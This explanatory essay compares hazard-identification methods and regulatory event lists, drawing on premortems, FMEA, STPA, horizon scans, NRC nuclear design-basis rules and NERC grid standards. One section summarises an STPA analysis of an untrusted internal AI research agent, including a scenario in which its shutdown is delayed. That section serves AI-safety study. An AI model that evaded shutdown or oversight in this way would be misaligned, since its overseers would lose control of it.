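The technique's usual name, "prospective hindsight", is also slightly misleading, because certainty matters more than hindsight. A premortem asks people to look back on an event and to be certain that it happened, and the researchers tested these two elements separately. People gave fuller explanations when they took the event as certain, and whether the event was in the past or the future made little difference.

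More reasons are still useful because a team can discard the bad ones later. FERC's failure mode teams similarly assume that each step leads to the next and judge likelihood only at the end. The experiment gives some support to that rule, though its participants were not engineers assessing a dam.

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence*, tested the premortem on a plan for a flu epidemic. The premortem reduced people's confidence in the plan more than other ways of criticising it did. This is probably healthy, since planners tend to be overconfident, but a team can lose confidence in a plan without finding the flaw that would make it fail.

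### Structured methods

Engineers have methods that rely less on inspiration. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a plant's design section by section and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to each flow, temperature or pressure. For "no flow" in a cooling pipe, the team asks what could stop the water and what would happen then. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team goes through the components and asks how each one could fail and how that would affect the rest.

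Ideally, researchers would apply each method to the same system, with a known set of hazards, and measure the share it found. Few comparisons come close to this. Potts and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, held two workshops on the same day about a community clinic for patients on blood-thinning drugs. One used a healthcare version of FMEA and identified 72 risks. The other used the structured what-if technique, a quicker method related to HAZOP, and identified 61. Each missed more than half of the risks the other found. Neither list overlapped much with the risks that earlier investigations and staff interviews had identified.

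These figures allow a rough guess at how much both workshops missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals in one catch and seeing how many of them turn up in a second. For hazards, if two searches find n₁ and n₂ with m in common, the total is about:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

The workshops could have had at most 30 risks in common. With an overlap of 30, the total would be about 146 risks, of which the workshops found 103 and missed about 43. A smaller overlap would mean that they missed more.

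The exact number is not very reliable. If the two workshops defined the scope of the problem differently, their lists would overlap less and the estimate would be too high. But some risks are so obvious that every team finds them, which makes the estimate too low. The method also cannot count hazards that no team can imagine.

Part of the disagreement comes from who does the analysis. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2009), in *Is failure mode and effect analysis reliable?*, had two teams at one hospital apply FMEA to the use of the same two antibiotics. Only about 17 percent of the failures appeared on both teams' lists. By contrast, Sulaman and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, analyzed a car's collision-avoidance system with both FMEA and a newer method, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), and got similar results.

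A regulator with money for two searches should therefore probably pay for two separate teams before considering which method each one uses. Practitioners' opinions about the best method are not much help. Strigini cites an experiment in which software engineers consistently believed they found more bugs by testing a program than by inspecting it, but the experiment's log showed that they found more by inspection.

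### STPA for frontier AI

STPA is meant for accidents caused by interactions between parts of a system. Slovic and colleagues mention an old example, the DC-10 airliner, whose designers had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems.

The analyst first lists the losses that the people involved want to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them. The analyst then maps who or what controls what, including managers, operators and software, and what feedback each of them gets. For every command on the map, the analyst asks how it could be unsafe. For example, staff might fail to give an order to shut down an AI system, give it when nothing is wrong, give it too late, or keep the system off for too long. Finally, the analyst works out why each of these might happen.

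In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA to an AI agent that does research inside the company that developed it, when the company does not know whether it can trust the agent. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, for this situation. Mylius started from a list of 18 hazards and followed one through all the steps.

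In one of the resulting scenarios, staff detect a serious problem but put off the shutdown because of ordinary office politics. Important research is unfinished, and the security team lacks the authority to insist. No component has failed, and a test of the model's capabilities would not reveal the hazard, so a safety framework built only around capability thresholds could easily leave it out.

This demonstrates STPA without comparing it with other systematic methods, and Mylius accepts that those might have found the same causes. The safety case was a sketch, never meant to be exhaustive, so finding omissions in it is a fairly weak test. The evidence that STPA is worth the effort comes mostly from a pilot at Google, where two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects, and knowing about these earlier would probably have prevented at least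 four major incidents. If that is right, it is a good result for the effort, but it relies on a judgement made after the incidents.

Mylius reviewed AI developers' safety frameworks in 2025 and found that several described workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but none described a systematic way to identify hazards. Ziosi and colleagues also found that developers and researchers have made only limited use of established hazard-analysis techniques for frontier AI.

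Mylius proposes using STPA alongside thresholds. Its results could show where a company needs a new threshold, emergency procedure or category of risk, so hazards it uncovers could be added to the pre-specified list. Because the method breaks the work into small, well-defined questions, language models could do a growing share of it. That would make it practical for a developer to repeat the analysis many times and check how much the results overlap. Repeated runs of one model would probably miss many of the same hazards, though, so a large overlap would be only weak evidence that the analysis was complete.

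### How a horizon scan works

HAZOP, FMEA and STPA all need a system to examine. A horizon scan looks for hazards that could come from anywhere. The conservation scientist William Sutherland and colleagues have run one every year since 2009, starting with *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2010* (2010). They use a version of the Delphi method, in which experts score items privately, discuss them and score them again. The procedure has changed a little over the years, but it goes roughly like this:

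1. Each participant asks colleagues about new or neglected issues and submits a few of them, with a short description and some evidence. This gives a long list, often of close to 100.
2. Everyone scores the long list privately, in recent scans from 1 to 1,000. A high score means that an issue is both little known and likely to matter. The organisers turn each person's scores into ranks, so that someone who gives high marks to everything has no extra influence, and they keep the top few dozen.
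3. Participants who did not propose an issue look into the evidence for it. The whole group then discusses the surviving issues one by one.
4. Everyone scores privately again, and the top 15 go into the published scan.

Private scoring makes it harder for senior people to push their favourites through, and the second round lets participants change their minds without announcing it. Giving each issue to someone other than its proposer is a sensible precaution, because people are usually better at finding flaws in other people's ideas than in their own.

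Under the scoring rule, a terrible hazard that everyone knows about should score badly because it is not new. A scan therefore does not rank risks, and an organisation would be mistaken to treat the top 15 as its list of priorities. A continuing review needs another way to track old dangers.

The procedure can miss hazards when participants compile the long list and when they first shorten it. The list contains only what came to mind for the participants and the people they asked, so the availability problem remains, although a few dozen specialists with different backgrounds will think of much more than any one of them. The first cut favours issues that many participants find plausible, so a hazard that only one of them understands will often drop out before that person has had a chance to explain it. Keeping the rejected candidates on file takes almost no effort.

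### What became of old scans

In *Ten Years On*, Sutherland and colleagues (2019) reviewed the first scan and found that three of its 15 issues had become especially prominent: microplastic pollution, synthetic meat, and the use of mobile sensors to monitor the environment. Microplastics are the most convincing success. Marine biologists had already published on them by 2009, but few policymakers were paying attention, and a decade later several governments had banned plastic microbeads in cosmetics. The scan picked this known but neglected hazard from a long list of candidates, which is what most horizon scanning can realistically achieve.

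It is harder to tell which of the other issues were false alarms. One was high-latitude volcanism, the idea that melting ice could set off eruptions. Reviewing issues after ten years works reasonably well for a trend like plastic pollution, but ten years without such eruptions is very little evidence against a rare catastrophe like this.

Health services have produced better data on forecasting accuracy. Britain's National Horizon Scanning Centre used to warn the health service about new drugs and devices that were likely to have a significant impact. In *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting*, Simpson and colleagues (2004) evaluated these predictions as they would a medical test, comparing them with experts' opinions of the actual impact three to five years later.

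| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Important technologies that the centre had flagged | 71% |
| Unimportant technologies that it had correctly passed over | 73% |
| Flagged technologies that turned out to be important | 14% |
| Technologies passed over that turned out to be unimportant | 98% |

The percentages and their margins of error fit a sample with only about seven important technologies, of which the centre identified five and missed two. It also flagged around 30 that proved unimportant. With so few important cases, the true hit rate could be from 36 to 92 percent.

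The 98 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because so few of the technologies mattered that dismissing all of them would have been right about 94 percent of the time. Although only 14 percent of the centre's warnings were right, it cut the list of technologies by more than two-thirds and kept most of the important ones. Seven warnings for each real development is a fine rate if a warning only leads someone to read a report, but a terrible one if every warning requires an expensive standing mitigation. This is a good reason to have a stage between noticing a hazard and imposing duties to address it.

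The two misses were technologies that the centre had assessed and judged unimportant. The figures leave out anything it never noticed. To count those misses, someone would need an independent list of everything that turned out to matter, and would then have to decide which items a competent scanner could have seen coming, which is difficult because hindsight makes almost everything look foreseeable. Vague entries are also a problem because a generous reader can match "new infectious diseases" to nearly any outbreak.

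A successful warning can also look mistaken. Simpson and colleagues point out that the centre existed partly to help control how new technologies spread, so its predictions of a technology's impact may have reduced that impact. Similarly, a scan could persuade a government to prevent the disaster it predicted.

Organisers could make these reviews more informative with little extra work. They could write down at the start what would count as a hit and by when. Ten years later, reviewers could draw up their own list of the decade's important developments before opening the old scan.

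### Rare events and expert experience

The mechanics probably beat the students because they had seen so many cars that would not start. Nobody has comparable experience with catastrophes. An engineer can spend a whole career on dams without seeing one fail, and so may never learn which of the dangers they dismissed were real. The mechanics' advantage was modest, and experts may have an even smaller one when the failure is rare and the technology is new.

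Experts who have to go beyond their data can do very badly. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could go before its clay foundation failed. Each also gave a range meant to have a 50 percent chance of containing the true height. None of the seven ranges contained it. If each range had really had a 50 percent chance, and the engineers' errors had been independent, the chance of all seven missing would have been 1 in 128.

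Strigini adds that the predictions fell into two clusters, with the true height between them. An outsider who knew only that the experts disagreed would have judged the uncertainty better than the experts did. But Strigini warns against applying such results to every profession. Researchers have watched few kinds of practitioner at work, and have found wide differences among them.

Analysts can sometimes estimate the risk in the "other" category, which covers causes missing from a list, without identifying those causes. In 1980, Slovic and colleagues noted that about 1 in 300 new dams failed when the reservoir first filled, and that engineers typically did not calculate a failure probability for new dams. If an engineer had added up the probabilities of failure from every listed cause and got 1 in 3,000, most of the risk was probably missing from the list, unless there was good reason to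 think that this dam was ten times safer than average.

This check needs a long record of failures in similar systems. A new technology has no such record, so its developers have to guess how much their list leaves out, and the experiments suggest they will underestimate it.

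## Nuclear power: design events and what lies beyond them

The designers of the first commercial nuclear plants had almost no record of accidents to work from. They and their regulators chose a set of severe accidents, called design-basis events, that every plant had to withstand. Testing a plant against the whole set, pass or fail, is called *deterministic safety analysis*. Estimates of how likely accidents are came later and have slowly become the basis for some decisions. In 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed relying on these estimates much more.

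### The broken pipe

The best-known design-basis event is a broken coolant pipe. Most reactors use water under high pressure to carry heat away from the fuel. If a large pipe breaks, the water escapes. Radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel even after the chain reaction has stopped, so the fuel can melt unless the water is replaced.

US rules require the analyst to assume that the largest pipe in the cooling system snaps and water pours out of both ends. In the traditional version of the calculation, the analyst also assumes that the reactor was running at 102 percent of its licensed power and that decay heat is 20 percent above the standard estimate. The analysis must cover the case in which the grid has failed. The analyst must also assume the single equipment failure that would make the accident worst, often the loss of an emergency diesel generator, which leaves the plant with about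 half its emergency cooling pumps. The analyst can count only equipment that meets the strict standards for "safety-related" components, which excludes ordinary pumps that would probably work.

The analyst must then show that the plant stays within the limits in the NRC's cooling rule, 10 CFR 50.46. The metal cladding around the fuel may not get hotter than 2,200°F (about 1,200°C), and no more than 17 percent of its thickness may oxidise. Hot cladding reacts with steam to produce hydrogen, and the amount may not exceed 1 percent of what would form if all the cladding reacted. The fuel must keep a shape that water can cool, and the cooling must continue for as long as necessary.

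The calculation ignores how often such a pipe breaks. Regulators consider likelihood earlier, when they decide which events go on the list, and the single-failure rule reflects a rough judgement that a second independent failure is too improbable to design for. After those decisions, a wrong estimate of the odds cannot change the result, which is an advantage when nobody knows the odds. The pessimistic assumptions also leave spare capacity, which may help in an accident that nobody analysed. Since 1988 the NRC has accepted more realistic calculations if the applicant accounts for the uncertainty, but they must still assume that the pipe breaks.

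The list of design-basis events also determines much of the spending. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* explains that the choice of events determines which components need more stringent treatment, and that these components cost much more to build, test and document.

The main weakness of a test that removes one component at a time is that real failures are not always single or independent. In 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to cable insulation while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire disabled all of one reactor's emergency cooling systems. Operators improvised and prevented damage to the fuel, but the test would not have revealed this risk.

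### Estimating the odds

In *probabilistic safety analysis*, analysts estimate the likelihood and harm of as many accident sequences as they can find. They start with an initiating event, such as a leak or a power failure, and trace what happens if each safety system works or fails. They then multiply the frequency of the initiating event by the chance of each later failure to get the frequency of the whole sequence.

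The 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first full-scale attempt to estimate the likelihood of reactor accidents. A team under the engineer Norman Rasmussen analysed two American plants and estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. Small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed more to this figure than the giant pipe break that had shaped the designs. Critics of the study complained that no list of accidents could be complete.

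A review panel in 1978 approved of the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for the executive summary. Two months later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and coolant escaped through the fairly small opening. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The accident is decent evidence that the study had examined the right kinds of failure, though one accident can't confirm an estimate of 1 in 20,000.

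Analysts now divide the work into three levels. Level 1 estimates the frequency of core damage. Level 2 adds the ways radioactive material could escape the plant, with the size and timing of each release. Level 3 estimates the harm to people and land outside. According to the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the rule proposed in July 2026, analyses of operating American plants normally cover Level 1 and a limited Level 2. Plant operators therefore know much more about the chance of an accident than about how it would affect people nearby.

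Each kind of analysis makes up for some of the other's faults. The single-failure test could not reveal the danger of a station blackout, in which a plant loses both the grid and its emergency generators, because a blackout takes several failures at once. Risk studies showed that this danger mattered a great deal, and in 1988 the NRC required plants to be able to cope with a blackout for a set time. Similarly, the NRC made a rule about failure of the automatic shutdown system in 1984, the year after the system failed twice at the Salem plant in New Jersey and operators had to shut the reactor down by hand.

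Both rules moved a type of event only part of the way to design-basis treatment. The NRC notes that experience with them has shown that plants can deal with such events adequately without full design-basis treatment. Regulators can therefore impose real duties for a hazard without imposing the most expensive ones.

### Sorting events by frequency

Developers of new kinds of reactor can use probabilities to decide whether an event is within or beyond the design basis. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, set out the method in its guidance document NEI 18-04, and the NRC endorsed it in Regulatory Guide 1.233 in 2020. The method applies to whole sequences of events, including the failures that follow the initiating event.

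A hypothetical reactor loses its normal cooling once in ten years. Its first backup fails 1 time in 500, its second 1 time in 100, and its last 1 time in 20.

| Category in NEI 18-04 | Frequency per year | Sample sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated operational occurrence | 1 in 100 or more often | Normal cooling stops and the first backup works (about 1 in 10) |
| Design-basis event | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 | The first backup fails and the second works (about 1 in 5,000) |
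| Beyond-design-basis event | Between 1 in 2 million and 1 in 10,000 | Two backups fail and the last works (about 1 in 500,000) |
| Below the cut-off | Less than 1 in 2 million | All three backups fail (1 in 10 million) |

The developer must still consider *beyond-design-basis events* in this scheme. It must estimate the radiation dose at the site boundary for every sequence in the first three rows and compare it with a target dose that is higher for rarer sequences. The target is 1 rem at a frequency of 1 in 100, 25 rem at 1 in 10,000 and 750 rem at 1 in 2 million. A dose of 750 rem would kill most people. The developer also repeats the analysis for the design-basis sequences with only safety-related equipment working, so the probabilistic method still includes a deterministic test.

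Applying a cut-off to each event separately could hide a lot of risk. Fifty kinds of accident, each with a frequency of 1 in 2.5 million a year, would all fall below the line, but their combined frequency would be 1 in 50,000 a year. An analyst could also push an accident under the line by dividing it into smaller ones, such as by treating a break in each stretch of pipe as a separate event. NEI 18-04 deals with this reasonably well. Developers group similar sequences into families before sorting them, and compare the total risk from all sequences with separate limits. They also keep sequences below the cut-off in the analysis to check for "cliff edges", where a slightly worse event would do far more harm.

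The method still depends on a thorough initial search for event sequences. The NRC provides separate guidance on that search in *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants*.

### After Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and a 45-foot tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. That July an NRC task force reported on the implications for American reactors. It found that letting them run posed no imminent danger, but it described the requirements for events beyond the design basis as a patchwork. The NRC had added to them piece by piece after particular safety concerns arose, and had left some of the protection to voluntary industry programmes, according to the task force. Its first recommendation was a coherent framework that would make defences against such events a regular part of the rules.

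The NRC never adopted that framework. In 2014 the commissioners turned down a staff proposal for a formal category of events just beyond the design basis. They had acted much faster on equipment. The NRC's *Section 7. Fukushima Issues* lists two orders from soon after the accident, one on strategies for coping with beyond-design-basis events and one on instruments to show the water level in spent fuel pools.

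The first order led to a system that the industry calls FLEX. Planners do not begin with an earthquake or a flood. They assume that every reactor on the site has lost all alternating-current power and its normal access to cooling water, for whatever reason, and work out how to keep the fuel cool. The response has three stages:

1. Operators use what is already installed, mainly batteries and pumps that run on the reactor's own steam.
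2. Before the batteries run out, staff bring up portable generators, pumps and hoses from stores on the site. Each site has at least one spare set, and staff can connect the equipment at more than one place in case debris or water blocks the first.
3. More equipment arrives from national depots in Memphis and Phoenix, which can reach any American plant within about a day.

FLEX is a standing mitigation for a listed scenario, but that scenario is defined as the loss of a function, whatever the cause. This avoids much of the difficulty of imagining every cause in advance, and it has the same economics as the general-purpose defence described earlier.

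The cause still matters in one respect, because it may destroy the equipment or stop anyone from reaching it. A flood could disable a generator stored in a shed, for example, so someone has to decide how large a flood the shed should withstand. This was the main dispute over the permanent rule, 10 CFR 50.155.

After Fukushima, the NRC told plants to recalculate their earthquake and flood hazards with modern methods. At many sites, the recalculated floods were higher than those in the original design. The NRC's staff wanted the rule to require protection against the recalculated hazards, but in January 2019 the commissioners voted three to two to remove that requirement. The final rule requires plants to give the portable equipment reasonable protection against natural events as large as those in the original design basis. In 2015, the commissioners had already dropped a requirement for guidelines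 on managing an accident after the fuel has begun to melt, leaving the guidelines as a voluntary commitment by the industry.

The majority of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission argued that it could deal with the new hazards plant by plant, and that the legal test for imposing new costs on existing plants did not justify a general requirement. The dissenters, Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns, objected that the rule would not require plants to prepare for hazards they now knew about. The dissenters seem right on the engineering, because a plant is most likely to need its portable pumps in a flood bigger than the one it was built for. The practical difference may be smaller than it looks, since most plants had already assessed their strategies against the new hazard figures, but they did this voluntarily and could stop.

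### The aircraft-impact rule

In 2026, the same rule on beyond-design-basis events became part of an argument about another hazard. Since 2009, 10 CFR 50.150 has required designers of new reactors to assess what would happen if someone deliberately flew a large airliner into the plant, and to show that the design would limit the harm with little action by operators. The crash is a listed scenario beyond the design basis, and designers must consider it while changes to the building are still cheap.

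In April 2025 an executive order required the NRC and other agencies to attach expiry dates to many energy regulations. The NRC included the aircraft rule in its first batch in December 2025, then withdrew it in January 2026 after critical comments from private citizens, state agencies and an academic group. It tried again in April 2026. The NRC's *The Sunset Rule* (2026) leaves the aircraft requirement in force until 8 April 2027, when it will lapse unless the agency extends it, by no more than five years at a time. Before deciding, the NRC must ask the public about the costs and benefits, and it has promised a full analysis.

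The NRC gives several reasons for dropping the aircraft requirement. When the commissioners adopted it, they called it an enhancement beyond "adequate protection", the legal minimum for nuclear safety. Airport security and stronger cockpit doors have since made a deliberate aircraft attack less likely. Other rules already cover accidental crashes near a site, and 10 CFR 50.155 requires plans for large fires and explosions, including those that an aircraft could cause. The NRC also dropped the requirement from Part 53, its new rules for advanced reactors, which require a comprehensive risk assessment.

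Critics replied that 10 CFR 50.155, which covers what staff do after a fire has started, was meant to complement the aircraft rule, which covers how thick the walls are. The NRC partly agreed, accepting that the two rules have "slightly different objectives" and that some designers would no longer have to consider a deliberate impact at the design stage. This concession is bigger than its wording suggests, because strengthening a plant's buildings is expensive once the plant is running.

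The agency's cost argument also partly supports the opposite conclusion. In 2009 the agency was considering large reactors inside massive containment buildings, which would resist an aircraft anyway, so the rule cost little more than the paperwork. Some newer designs may lack such a building, and they would cost much more to protect because they start with less protection. The NRC says that smaller sites and passive safety features make up for at least part of this, which may well be true for some designs. Assessing each design would be the obvious way to find out.

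Deliberate attacks fit badly into any system that classifies events by frequency, since an attacker can choose the target that defenders consider improbable. This is a reason to judge the requirement by the harm an impact would do and the cost of preventing it, though it does not prove that the requirement is worth its cost.

The expiry date also puts the burden on those who want to keep the scenario. It will drop off the list unless the agency acts, whereas a listed scenario normally stays until someone justifies removing it. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO* reports that the NRC plans to give all its future regulations conditional expiry dates of no more than five years. Regular review is a good way to remove obsolete duties, but five years without a catastrophe is no reason to drop a duty that guards against a rare one.

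### The July 2026 proposal

A second executive order, in May 2025, directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and to focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks". On 1 July 2026, the agency announced the resulting package of 17 changes. One would define "design basis event" and "beyond design basis event" as general terms in the main reactor regulations for the first time.

The NRC argues that the current list suits the reactors it was based on, which are large and cooled by ordinary water. Designers of other reactors have to work out which entries apply to them, and may spend money addressing accidents that are very unlikely in their plants. Officials also complain of long debates over whether a new design needs a formal exemption. The NRC expects the full package of 17 changes to save it and the industry $1.86 billion before discounting. This figure does not isolate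 the value of the new definitions.

The numbers are in a draft guide that goes with the rule. In the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), the NRC's expert advisers describe three bands:

| Frequency of the initiating event, per reactor-year | What the applicant must do |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 or more often | Use the traditional pessimistic methods and show that safety-related equipment can cope |
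| Between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10,000 | Use realistic assumptions, count any equipment the event has not disabled, and check for cliff edges |
| Less than 1 in 1 million | Nothing, unless another regulation covers the event |

To allow for uncertainty, applicants would use the upper end of each event's estimated frequency range. An event with a best estimate of 1 in 30,000 would still count as a design-basis event if its frequency could plausibly be as high as 1 in 9,000. Some events would belong in the top band whatever their frequency, such as a disturbance that a single mistaken operator command could cause.

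These bands look like those in NEI 18-04, but they classify the events that start sequences rather than whole sequences. In the hypothetical reactor above, all four rows begin with the same loss of normal cooling, so the draft guide would put that event in the top band and test it in the traditional way. NEI 18-04 has a separate category for the case in which two backups fail, but the draft guide leaves that case out unless another rule covers it, as one does for station blackout. The NRC chose initiating events because data on them are easier to get and because applicants would not need a full probabilistic analysis. However, this choice gives up the main thing that probabilistic analysis added, which was attention to combinations of failures.

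The change would not only shorten the list. In the NRC's *737th Meeting Advisory Committee On Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)* (2026), the transcript of a discussion in July, the NRC's Kevin Coyne went through what happens when the agency sorts familiar events by their record:

- Loss of a safety-grade electrical bus, which distributes power to essential equipment, happens about once in 1,000 reactor-years. It would probably join the design-basis events.
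- A control rod shooting out of the core is rare enough that it would probably leave them.
- The complete break of a large coolant pipe would be an exception, because 10 CFR 50.46 would still apply to it.
- Failure of the automatic shutdown system would keep its own rule too, however low the estimate.

So the most famous design-basis event would remain one because of a separate rule, largely regardless of its frequency.

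The executive order asked for "data-backed" thresholds. Data can directly support thresholds for electrical faults, but not for the rarest events. If an event has never happened in T reactor-years, the usual upper limit on its frequency, with 95 percent confidence, is about 3/T. The world's nuclear plants have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the limit for an event that has never happened anywhere is about 1 in 7,000 per reactor-year, which is still in the top band. Lowering the limit to 1 in a million from the record alone would take 3 million reactor-years without the event. Placing an event in the bottom band therefore requires a model, or data on separate parts combined with assumptions. These may be good, but an applicant with a new design will have less to check them against.

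The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards called the approach viable and supported the package in general terms. Its most important reservation concerns defence in depth, the use of several independent layers of protection. The draft guide treats compliance with the existing regulations as proof that a plant has enough layers. The committee accepted this for large water-cooled reactors, whose operating experience shaped those regulations. It did not think this was evident for designs with unfamiliar coolants and little operating history, and suggested assessing their defence in depth separately. It also recommended limits on the consequences of events in each band, and warned that NEI 18-04 uses the same terms with different meanings.

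At the July meeting, Jon Facemire of the Nuclear Energy Institute called the thresholds reasonable but asked whether developers using NEI 18-04 could now switch to the higher cut-off of 1 in a million. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a long-standing critic of the industry, said the NRC was "going in the direction of chaos". He argued that public confidence depends on common standards that do not rest on the staff's discretion.

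"Chaos" is too strong for a system in which the NRC still has to approve every design, but Lyman's concern about the numbers is reasonable. The NRC staff deliberately put them in the guide rather than the rule so that applicants could propose their own thresholds. If each applicant can argue for a different threshold, a list loses much of its advantage of being easy for outsiders to check. Even some supporters of reform are cautious. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) prefers narrow adjustments to sweeping change, and McGuire reports that the Nuclear Innovation Alliance wants the NRC to keep guardrails and make sure its many new rules do not contradict each other.

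Public comment closed on 31 August. In *Executive Order 14300* (2026), slides for a meeting that month, the NRC estimated that it would publish the final rule in December 2026, after the executive order's deadline of 23 November. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, had said that the commissioners might not review it until early 2027, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. The definitions would be compulsory only for applications received at least 180 days after the rule takes effect. Existing plants could adopt them, but the staff intend to require any plant that does so to adopt the whole scheme.

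A more flexible system needs more from the people who review applications. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the NRC had lost its most senior and experienced staff. The agency is also narrowing the work of its outside advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) describes a rule, published on 17 November, under which the committee would concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" issues. It would stop reviewing the NRC's safety research every three years and lose its right to recommend a new regulation and get an answer within 90 days.

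The committee's chairman has welcomed the change, and the commissioners could still ask the committee for advice on any subject. But the right to recommend a regulation is one of the few formal ways for people outside the NRC's staff to get a neglected hazard onto the list. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December.

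## Electricity grids and bank stress tests: lists that are revised

The NRC never adopted a general framework for events beyond the design basis. Under a simpler arrangement, planners of the North American electricity grid must study the worst events on their list but need not pay to prevent them.

### Two tiers of contingency

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, which FERC approves for the United States. One of them, TPL-001, requires planners to assess their part of the grid every year against a table of contingencies, such as the loss of a line or a transformer. "Planning events" are the more commonplace ones, and "extreme events" are rarer but potentially much worse. NERC's *Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation for Approval* (2018), which asked FERC to accept a revised version of the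 standard, shows how the same equipment failure can appear in both tiers:

| | Planning event | Extreme event |
|---|---|---|
| Short circuit | Between one of a line's three conductors and the ground | Across all three conductors |
| Further failure | A protection component that has no duplicate | The same |
| What the planner looks for | Any breach of the performance requirements | Cascading, the uncontrolled spread of outages |
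| Duty if the planner finds it | Write a corrective action plan | Evaluate possible remedies |

In a hypothetical example, a power line has a single relay, the device that detects a short circuit and tells the circuit breakers to disconnect the line. Lightning causes a short circuit between one conductor and the ground. The relay would normally clear it in about a tenth of a second, but the planner must assume that the relay fails. Backup equipment then disconnects the line after a deliberate delay, which is meant to give the main relay time to work, and it may disconnect several healthy lines as well. If the simulation shows a nearby power station falling out of step with the rest of the grid, the standard is breached and the planner must write a corrective action plan. A second relay is the obvious remedy, but the planner can choose any other that works.

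Now suppose the grid survives this fault, so no plan is necessary. The planner runs the simulation again with all three conductors short-circuiting at once, and outages cascade across the region. The planner must work out what would make the event less likely or less damaging, but may then decide to do nothing, even though the remedy could well be the same second relay at the same price.

NERC defends the difference by pointing to cost. It argues that planners should understand what an extreme event could do, then weigh the remedies against the event's probability, their other priorities and their customers' interests. FERC had accepted in 2006 that the standard should not require improvements for improbable events if nobody can justify the expense.

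Some evidence suggests that the event is improbable. NERC reviewed more than 12,000 cases since 2011 in which protection equipment did not work properly. Only 28 involved a short circuit across all three conductors, and a breaker failed to open in only 10 of those. None of the 10 led to a disturbance big enough to report under NERC's rules for major events. The rarity of such failures is a fairly good argument for the lower tier, but their lack of serious consequences is a much weaker one. Even if a quarter of such failures caused a major disturbance, the chance of seeing none in ten would be about 6 percent.

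The extreme tier also has an open-ended entry for other events that, based on operating experience, could disturb a wide area. Planners can therefore study a new hazard before anyone amends the standard, provided they think of it.

### Promoting a hazard: twenty years

For a long time the table covered only certain types of relay and ignored other protection components. In March 2009 NERC warned the industry that the failure of a single component had caused three significant disturbances in the previous five years. The warning was only advice. It suggested that owners fix such weak points when routine evaluations revealed them, and that they start estimating what a proper review would take. Turning the advice into a duty took much longer:

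| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2009 | NERC issues the advisory |
| September 2011 | FERC tells its staff to explore the problem with NERC |
| August 2012 | NERC's board approves a formal request for data from the industry |
| September 2015 | Two NERC subcommittees report that the risk warrants action |
| October 2018 | The industry approves the fifth draft of a revised standard |
| January 2020 | FERC approves the standard |
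| July 2023 | The standard takes effect |
| July 2025 | Planners must have corrective action plans for the newly listed failures |
| July 2029 | The planned grid must meet the performance requirements for those failures |

The two subcommittees concluded that the problem was not endemic and was less common on higher-voltage parts of the grid, but that in some places a single failure could still set off a cascade. They recommended more study of short circuits across all three conductors, as an extreme event. This was a partial promotion, like the NRC's rule on station blackout, because planners got a wider duty to correct the milder version of the failure but only a wider duty to study the severe one.

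Some of the delay led to a better rule. The data showed that the risk depends a lot on which component fails, and the revised table lists four kinds: relays, communication links, the direct-current supply at a substation, and control circuits. It leaves out the sensors that measure voltage and current, because their failure is less likely to stop a breaker from opening.

The revised table also sensibly lets planners ignore the failure of a communication link with no duplicate if a control centre monitors it and would learn of a fault promptly. The same exemption covers the direct-current supply and the coil that opens a breaker. Monitoring can replace a duplicate here because these components usually break some time before anyone needs them, which leaves time for a repair. It would not be a sensible substitute for a hazard that gives no warning.

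The rest of the delay is harder to defend. Companies vote on the NERC standards they would have to follow, and this one got 66.69 percent approval, just above the required two-thirds. A drafting team that needs so many votes has a strong reason to set lenient deadlines. NERC said that planners would have to work through the studies with equipment owners and protection engineers, and that some owners would have to install new equipment. That is a fair reason to phase the standard in over several years, but owners had known about the problem since 2009.

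### Extreme heat and cold

A newer standard, TPL-008-1, took 20 months from order to approval, whereas the change on protection failures took more than eight years from FERC's first instruction. FERC ordered the new standard in June 2023, after several episodes of extreme weather, including the February 2021 winter storm in Texas. NERC submitted it in December 2024, nobody protested, and FERC approved it the following February (FERC, 2025). The industry had recently experienced the hazard, and FERC had already decided that there would be a standard and roughly what it should contain.

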